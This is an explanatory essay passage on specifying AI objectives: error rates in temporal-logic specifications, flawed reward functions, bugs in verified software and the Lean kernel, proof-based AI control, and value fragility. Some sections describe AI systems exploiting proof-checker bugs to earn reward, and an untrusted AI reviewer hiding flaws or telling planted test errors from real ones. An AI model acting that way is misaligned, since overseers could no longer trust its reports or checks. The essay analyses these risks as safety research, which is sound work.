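| Group | Wrong formulas | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

These error rates are probably higher than for everyday requirements, because the surveys used questions that people had trouble with in an earlier round. The surveys also gave participants no program to check what a formula meant.

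Training makes a large difference. In a 2024 follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave the 2022 test to students on an advanced course at a British university, who got 92% of the answers right, counting the easier questions. When the same course moved on to a version of LTL for finite sequences, 21% of the students' formulas were wrong in one year and 25% in the next. Researchers at a symposium on that version got 34% wrong, and students in an embedded-systems course, who were new to temporal logic, got 63% to 66% wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the percentages don't show that the researchers were worse than the students.

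Some errors come from English words that mean something different in LTL. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A parent who says "no cookies until your homework is done" would consider the rule kept if the child never did the homework and never had a cookie. In LTL that breaks the rule, because "until" also requires that the homework gets done. About half of the 57 students on the logic course missed this requirement in at least one answer.

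### Reading somebody else's rule

A team that writes a bad formula may still be safe if a reviewer notices. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people review robot specifications. STL is signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express measurements and time limits. (Their subtitle is *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*.)

The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and taught them a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant judged whether 30 specifications for the blue team's movements were valid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. The other two possible answers were that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

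Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged a specification valid, even when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree measurably helped. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong as when right.

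A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples helped people judge specifications. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A second group did the same, but software also checked that their paths obeyed the specification. The two groups scored 66% and 67%, against 62% for people who drew nothing, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

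The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Another weakness is that the exercise required participants who were inclined to approve to find more wins, when a reviewer needs to search for a loss.

In the earlier illustration, 300 of every 1,000 proposed specifications are correct. If reviewers judged both correct and faulty specifications with this 65% accuracy, they would approve 195 correct ones and 245 faulty ones. Only 44% of the specifications they approved would be correct, compared with 30% before review. The figure would be lower if they leaned towards approval, as Siu's participants did.

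Software can help by showing a reader behaviour they wouldn't have thought of. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns the dangerous traffic situations in an international standard into STL formulas. The researchers used a program that displays examples of what a formula allows, and revised the formula whenever an example surprised them until they were satisfied. They have backgrounds in logic and still found the program useful. They didn't report how many of their first drafts were wrong.

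### Rewards that experts designed

Reward functions are closer to AI objectives than rules about lights are. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 30 reinforcement learning experts wrote reward functions for a very simple world. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

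Each expert had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A correct reward function gives 1 for each step when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. But agents can be slow to learn from such a sparse reward, so designers often add hints, such as some reward for drinking.

Of the 30 experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to rate how good each situation was, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over many steps. As an invented example of how this goes wrong, suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. These scores put the three situations in the right order.

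Suppose an agent travelling between the water and the food spends 8 of every 24 steps in each of the three situations. It collects 8 × 1 + 8 × 0.8 + 8 × 0 = 14.4. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty about 90% of the time, so it collects 24 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 17.3, and does better by never eating. If the expert lowers 0.8 to 0.5, the totals become 12 and 10.8, and the agent goes to eat.

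Designers usually look for such mistakes by training an agent and watching it. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. But a reward can work with one learning algorithm, or one choice of settings, and fail with others, as happened to 68% of the experts in the experiment. Booth and colleagues also tested thousands of rewards for the same world and found that a reward's rank under one set-up was largely unrelated to its rank under another. Good behaviour from one trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward expresses the task.

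Published reward functions have similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars and found several common design flaws. They corresponded with the researchers behind many of the papers to get the details right.

One of the checks compares three outcomes: completing a drive, staying parked and crashing. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. A reward can produce the same ranking and still score driving above parking when the risk of a crash is far too high, so the check also calculates how likely a crash must be before parking scores higher.

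For example, suppose a designer gives a reward of 100 for completing a 10-kilometre drive, 0 for staying parked and −200 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is q, driving is worth 100(1 − q) − 200q = 100 − 300q, which is positive when q is below one third. A car that crashes on 30% of its trips, or about once every 33 kilometres, would still set off, because its average reward is 10.

If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can average a million kilometres per crash, q has to be below one in 100,000. The penalty for a crash would have to be about 10 million instead of 200. Tests in good weather may never reveal the mistake, because a car that can drive safely earns more by doing so. The mistake matters when the car can't drive safely, for instance in thick fog.

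Such checks take a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no other framework for validating driving rewards, and considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more automatic method, which measures how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match those a person states. The paper warns that the result may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

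### Bugs in proved software

Specialists spend years on each verified software project, with a proof assistant or automatic verifier to help them. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". If she is right, proving that a program meets its requirements would prevent few accidents.

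Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers so the service survives if one fails. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading code and running tests.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
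|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols | 0 | None found |
| The specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to ignore a repeated request |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program was correct |
| The layer connecting proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment lost data |

The bug about repeated requests was in IronFleet's specification. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, and the network delivers the message twice. The server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code to switch off duplicate detection, and the verifier still accepted the program.

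IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't agree that it was a mistake. They said they had known about it and didn't take the relevant guarantee to include handling duplicates. So this was a specification error only if users expected more than the developers did. Fonseca and colleagues thought users generally would, and the developers added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

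The other specification bug was a check that couldn't fail. In one of Chapar's example programs, a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. But after finding the post, the program checked that the post existed instead of checking for the photo.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, and Chapar's developers assumed that the network would never lose or repeat a message. In another case, the proof didn't cover memory use, and a function generated from proved code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

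Proof seems to have worked well where the developers used it. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the verified systems' protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. They found many such errors in the records of mature unverified systems. But the three verified systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample.

Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, which seems to contradict Leveson, but she was writing about accidents. A distributed database also has a fairly clear purpose, and computer scientists had spent decades defining what it should guarantee.

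Compilers, which translate code into processor instructions, show a similar pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in total when they tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

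CompCert did translate some programs wrongly, but the errors came from its front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. One compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false because the front end had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Another fault was that CompCert's formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent. A separate program, the assembler, caught these. After about six years of computing time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong translations in the latest development version.

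This fits the view of seL4's developers that their assumptions are more likely to cause trouble than their proof. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* gives recent examples from programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi's developers proved correct. Raft has a formal specification, but it covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers have to fill in the rest. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

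### Specifications from language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write specifications as well as code. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues asked models to write a program, a formal specification and a proof for each of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a correct specification, one that accepted all the correct results and no incorrect ones, about half the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. But the tasks were short exercises with clear descriptions in English.

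Later models have still produced such errors in harder work, such as the FrodoKEM component and the proof about "weak" natural latents.

Language models also write reward functions. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counts the failures of two earlier methods, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects.

| Result | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The robot got a high reward but failed the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
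| The reward gave the robot nothing useful to learn from | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Total | 31.6% | 17.3% |

The first kind of failure is more dangerous, because anyone watching only the reward would think training had succeeded. The second is easy to notice, since the robot learns nothing. The counts come from researchers who were promoting a rival method and had a reason to make the older methods look bad.

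### How much of this applies to AI objectives?

These error rates could be too pessimistic for a serious attempt to specify a safe objective. Most of the people who reviewed robot specifications had never seen temporal logic and were working on a game for a few dollars. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that were known to cause trouble. A team specifying an AI's objective would have experts, plenty of time, software to generate examples and colleagues to check the result. The developers of verified systems worked more like this, and their specifications had far fewer known errors.

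The rates could also be too optimistic, because the participants were told what to express, such as that the light should come on once or that the agent should stay fed. People writing an AI objective would first have to work out what they want, so they could also make intent errors.

Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in a specification language called Z. The best predictor of accuracy was years of work with formal methods, not the type of training. Experience may therefore be the hardest thing to supply, since nobody has years of it with objectives for very capable AI.

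Longer specifications are more likely to contain errors, even when experts write them very carefully. Suppose a team with good tools gets only 2% of requirements wrong, far below the 28% that researchers got wrong when they formalised rules about lights. If the errors are independent, a specification with five requirements, the number in the 2015 list for corrigibility, has a 90% chance of being free of errors (0.98⁵). With 50 requirements, the chance is about 36%, and with 500 it is about 0.004%. Some errors would be harmless, and errors that share a cause would cluster in fewer specifications, so the chance of a correct specification would fall more slowly than this. But these experiments give much more reason to hope for a correct rule about shutdown than for a correct specification of everything people value.

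## What do computer-checked proofs settle, and what do they leave open?

A team that gets its specification right can still make errors in the proof, which are the kind computers are best at catching. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty 2025 proof of the resampling theorem. Using a proof assistant also takes much less work now than it did then, because AI systems can write the formal proofs.

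### How a proof assistant works

Someone who uses a proof assistant such as Lean writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

P and Q can be any two claims, and ∧ means "and". The part before := is the statement that if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The part after it is the proof term, an expression that builds evidence for the conclusion out of evidence for the premises. Here h is the evidence for "P and Q". It has one half for P and one for Q, and the proof term swaps them.

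Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. It therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ here because the first half is evidence for P where the statement needs evidence for Q.

People usually build long proof terms with tactics, which are commands that search for a suitable term. Tactics may be complicated, buggy or written by an AI, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't have to trust them. The kernel, a small and carefully written part of the proof assistant, checks every term the tactics produce against the rules of the logic and rejects any invalid proof.

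### What users still have to trust

A theorem that Lean has accepted can still mislead people if something is wrong with one of these:

- *The kernel.* A bug in it could let an invalid proof through.
- *The axioms.* Lean proofs normally rest on three standard ones, but anyone can add more, including the conclusion they want. Lean will list the axioms behind a theorem on request.
- *The compiler and the hardware.* The kernel is itself a program running on a chip, and either could go wrong. Running the proof through an independently written checker on another machine makes this very unlikely to matter.
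- *The statement.* It has to mean what its author intended.

Some Lean tactics require the user to trust more than the kernel. One called native_decide runs a compiled program and takes its answer as proof, so the user must also trust Lean's whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that known compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of False, Lean's name for a claim that is never true.

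Doubts about the axioms matter less for many safety theorems than for most of mathematics. Suppose the axioms prove that a program never breaks some rule, whatever its input and however long it runs. If that were false, some input would lead to a violation after a finite number of steps, and running the program that far would prove it. The axioms would then prove both the theorem and its opposite. So, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out, a theorem of this kind is true as long as the axioms don't contradict each other.

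The statement is the hard part. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no person ever reads a proof. Review comes down to asking whether the proof passed the kernel and whether the statement is the intended one, and only the first question has a mechanical answer. This theorem, for instance, passes:

`theorem no_harm (harm t : Nat) (h₁ : t < 5) (h₂ : t > 10) : harm = 0 := by omega`

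Suppose the theorem to be proved is that a robot injures nobody if its stopping time is both less than 5 and more than 10. The theorem is true, but only because no number meets both conditions, and anything follows from contradictory premises. The same proof would show that the robot injures a million people. A team could make this mistake if one engineer used seconds for the stopping time required by the rules and another used milliseconds for the time measured in the laboratory.

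Lean is working correctly here. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the report of a large collaboration that used Lean, distinguishes proving False from contradictory premises from a soundness bug, which lets someone prove False from no premises at all. Authors can guard against contradictory premises by also proving that at least one situation meets all their premises. With this robot, they would fail at once and notice the contradiction. The check doesn't help when the premises are consistent but false of every real robot.

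### Bugs in the kernel

Proof checkers do have soundness bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper on verifying Coq's type checker that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. In 2026, people found several soundness bugs in Lean within a short time. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack Lean. An OpenAI agent used one of these to prove False in two different ways.

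*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase for this period, the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". It argues that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath, and so on without end. This is correct, but it is a weak objection to computer-checked proofs in ordinary mathematics. Someone proving a theorem honestly is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug, and once the developers fix a bug, they can recheck every old proof with the new version.

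The bugs are more worrying when an AI writes the proofs. Developers often train these systems by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, which also rewards any invalid proofs that it accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that an AI could exploit in this way. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. The paper recommends using patched versions, inspecting the axioms behind every result, and making the checks as strict as possible when they determine an AI's reward.

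### What formal proof costs now

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about groups with an odd number of elements, after about two years of work. Kornai reports that 15 people, many of them part-time, needed six years to produce a version verified in Coq, a proof assistant, even though other mathematicians had already tidied up the original argument. They finished in 2012 with about 170,000 lines of code, containing 15,000 definitions and 4,200 theorems.

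AI systems now do this kind of work in hours. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to company figures quoted in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs written by the model. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's own prices, excluding formalisation.

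Formal proofs can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. That is about 67,000 lines a page, compared with about 670 for the odd-order theorem. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that the proof relied on, which nobody had yet formalised.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI produced them by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript (Retraction Watch,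 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others.

Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. The true error rate is probably higher, since few people can have read most of the manuscripts closely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the remaining proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

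In AI safety, proof errors could soon be the easiest of the five kinds to remove. If researchers can state a safety theorem formally, and it is true and not too hard, an AI may be able to prove it for them. The other four kinds would remain, though, and in the earlier example with five conditions, making the proof certain lowered the risk only slightly.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

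People usually read a proof in ordinary language and take the Lean version as evidence that what they have read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this can be a mistake. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim with a wrong proof. The claim was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and the proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to turn the argument into Lean, Astra found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the argument that the user had written was still wrong.

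They found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In one lemma in the paper, controlling m derivatives of a certain function requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different series. Another estimate differs in both form and proof between the two versions.

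Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the result is probably correct, but anyone who uses the stronger lemma from the paper is relying on something Lean hasn't checked. Engineers could make the same mistake with a safety theorem if they relied on the explanation to tell which parts of the design matter, then changed a part that only the formal proof depends on.

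Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. This result is about the worst case, and people regularly translate ordinary theorems into Lean successfully.

### A machine-checked argument for morality

Kornai hoped to use proof assistants on ethics itself. He wanted to turn an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth into a verified theorem that would bind any AI able to reason. In outline, it runs:

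- I do something voluntarily for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good.
- I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
- I must therefore regard them as necessary goods, and claim a right to them.
- What gives me this right is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everyone else who does.

The approach is attractive partly because nobody has to write a utility function. Kornai compared the theorem to the proof that no one can square the circle with ruler and compass. That proof holds for an AI regardless of its goals. He accepted that the result would rule out only serious harm and would leave out much of what people value.

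Philosophers disagree about whether Gewirth's argument works. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen, who thought that its conclusion "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the error. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised the argument in Isabelle. They found that it can be made valid, but they had to choose definitions for terms such as "good" and state premises that Gewirth had left implicit. One of these, roughly, is that whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to be so. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether an agent has to accept premises like this, which a proof assistant can't settle.

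Even a flawless version of the proof wouldn't stop an AI from locking people up. It would show only that the AI contradicts itself by doing so. Kornai's comparison is with squaring the circle, which an AI can't do however hard it tries. Kornai conceded that people often live with contradictions without much trouble. He also worried that an AI might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, much as people deny that insects are. Neither problem is an error in the proof, since the first is about whether the AI cares about consistency and the second is about whether a premise applies.

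### Trusting a successor's proofs

MIRI ran into a logical difficulty in its work on self-verifying provers. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. To build a smarter successor that follows the same rule, it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is in fact safe, because it can't predict what the successor will do.

By Löb's theorem (1955), if T is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. The AI would therefore have to prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the AI can't. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The AI could give its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but then each generation would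 have to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial way round this problem using the proof assistant HOL4. They added an axiom that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which lets HOL4 infer a statement from the fact that the statement has a proof. To extend the method to systems that replace themselves, they needed an infinite hierarchy of such axioms. The approach works if the axioms are acceptable, but people then have to trust the axioms instead.

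Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes the more general problem that any checker needs a checker of its own. Letting a program verify itself doesn't help much, because an error could make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that checking can make a proof more likely to be correct, but never certain. Mathematicians have always worked with this uncertainty, and a few independent checkers can make it much smaller than the doubt about whether the statement being proved is the right one.

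### Can a proof cover the world outside the computer?

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only sure way to control an AI smarter than its makers, since no amount of intelligence lets it do what is provably impossible. In their scheme an untrusted AI designs something, such as the software for a power station, and supplies a proof that the design meets a specification, which a simple program then checks. Although finding the proof may take great intelligence, checking it doesn't, so people can use the design without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted chips that would run only programs with such proofs. They thought these methods could stop a terrorist group from using AI to make a virus, because the AI, chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would all need proofs of safety to operate.

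*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and others, proposed something similar in 2024, but with a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

Andrew Dickson replied the same year that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete enough symbolic description of the world. Engineers had formally verified part of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing system, but they proved only that the digital design was correct, not that the rover would land safely. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

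He thought the threats that worry people most would be much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would need something like a simulation of the human body. In 2022 the state of the art was simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. The researchers would also need to know the body's starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof about a DNA machine, a buyer wouldn't know whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

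Omohundro answered with the example of bridges, which engineers build by rules whose limits they know. Most bridges stand for decades without anyone simulating every atom. A proof assistant could certify that a new design follows the rules, and anyone could check the certificate without relying on the designer. Another participant objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stay up. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. A powerful AI with a wrong objective would be roughly like that designer.

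Omohundro agreed that current engineering standards wouldn't withstand such an adversary. He said his main proposals were more mundane than Dickson supposed: programs without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak its encryption keys, and limits on the computing power an AI can use. The DNA proposal can also be read narrowly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proof requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a model of the body. But such a machine might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

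Software can also be hard to specify. One reader of Dickson's essay accepted that programmers could prove what their own program does, but doubted they could prove it would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because they would need a formal description of every system it might contact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general version of this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the safety argument then depends on whether the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the time listing the dangers directly.

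Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and OpenAI's results since then suggest that this forecast was, if anything, too cautious. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would help with proofs. He had doubts about models and specifications, where there has been no comparable breakthrough. The case for verified software and hardware is therefore much stronger than in 2023, but the case for proving that an AI's actions will be good for people has hardly changed. Verified hardware also restrains only an AI that runs on it, and Omohundro acknowledged that an AI hiding elsewhere could be a huge problem.

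The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has funded work on the more ambitious goal. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe, and the agency built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on the idea. In August 2026 ARIA moved this area of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the remit continues in full, for both future programmes and seed funding, and that the change affected no active funding.

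### Can AI systems check the specification too?

AI systems have begun to find mistakes in statements as well as in proofs, including the missing assumptions in papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes and gave the line numbers. But they had told it which lemma to check and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how often it would notice such a problem unprompted.

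In both cases the AI had a written text to compare with the formal one, but no such text exists for a safe objective. An AI reviewer could still help by describing situations in which an objective would produce surprising behaviour and asking the people who wrote it whether they would be happy with the result.

Researchers can use a proof from an untrusted AI because the proof checker's kernel checks it regardless of the AI's aims, but there is no equivalent check for an AI reviewer's judgement that a specification is good. If researchers need a safe objective because they can't be sure what their AI systems are aiming at, they can't be sure what the reviewer is aiming at either, and a reviewer with bad aims might approve an objective that suits it.

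An untrusted reviewer's objections are still useful. If it describes a case in which a robot tapes over its own sensor and gets a perfect score, people can check the case themselves. A false objection wastes their time but doesn't make the objective worse. The reviewer's approval is much less useful, because a reviewer that has found no flaws gives the same answer as one that is hiding them.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all keep quiet for the same reason. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss a given flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that training has given both the same reason to hide the flaw. The chance that neither reports it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding a hundred more reviewers from the same training process would not bring it below 5%.

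Researchers can partly test an AI reviewer by planting errors in specifications and counting how many it reports. A low score would rule the reviewer out, but a high score is harder to interpret, because an AI that can tell planted errors from real ones might report every planted error and still not report a real one.

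## Does a specification have to be exactly right?

If neither people nor AI reviewers can be sure that an objective is free of errors, it matters how much harm a small error would do. Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 90% chance of disaster relied on the belief that small errors are usually fatal, which Yudkowsky shared.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky set out this belief in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined an AI that has almost all of humanity's values but lacks boredom, so it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real, so it would feel as if it had made great discoveries without making any.

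He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss would make the future worthless, not that every error is fatal. In the essay, he mostly states this conclusion and refers readers to his earlier posts for the argument.

Whether leaving one value out of a specification ruins the outcome depends on how values combine. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers value as a product of factors. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between pleasure, p, and novelty, n, and the result is worth √(p × n). The best split is 50 of each, which is worth 50. If the AI's designers give pleasure 60% of the weight, it splits the resources 60 to 40, and the result is worth about 49, a loss of 2%. If they leave out novelty, it spends everything on pleasure and the result is worth nothing.

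If the result were worth √p + √n instead, leaving out novelty would reduce its value by only about 29%. So the argument is strongest when the objective omits something that nothing else can make up for. All of Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind, so they give little evidence about an objective that includes everything but gets some of the weights slightly wrong.

Commenters in the thread *What is human morals and metamorals?* raised other objections. One agreed that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Another pointed out that people's values differ too, so a future built on human values could still horrify some humans. If any small difference in values were fatal, a perfect specification of one person's values would be a disaster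 for nearly everybody else. If that is implausible, then a specification can contain some small errors without being disastrous.

### When an incomplete objective ends badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when omitting something people care about from an objective leads to disaster. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score as high as it can.

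Suppose a town cares about food, x, and clean water, y, and its welfare is

U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. Each unit of water the town loses doubles the harm from lack of water, and the same is true of food. The total amount of water and food, x + y, can't exceed 4 units. The town starts with plenty of water and tells the robot to maximise food.

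| Food | Water | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

The robot helps at first, then does more and more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete objective can push welfare below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
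- Something the objective leaves out can fall low enough.

The harm depends on both conditions. If the water level can't go below 0, the robot has to stop at 4 units of food, and the town is no worse off than when it started. If welfare were x + y, extra food would always make up for lost water, and the robot could continue forever without doing harm.

The outcome in the paper's own example is much milder than in its theorem. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the site is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a value of 20. If the system maximises revenue plus engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a value of 14.1. The designers lose 29% of the possible value, and the worst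 feasible result is only −20.

This example doesn't meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, although they say it does. The theorem requires resource use to rise as any attribute rises, but the square of a negative number falls as the number rises. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem. Both conditions are also plausible for a very powerful AI, since it could reduce things people need, such as breathable air, far below a survivable level. A weaker system might run out of ways to raise its score long before then.

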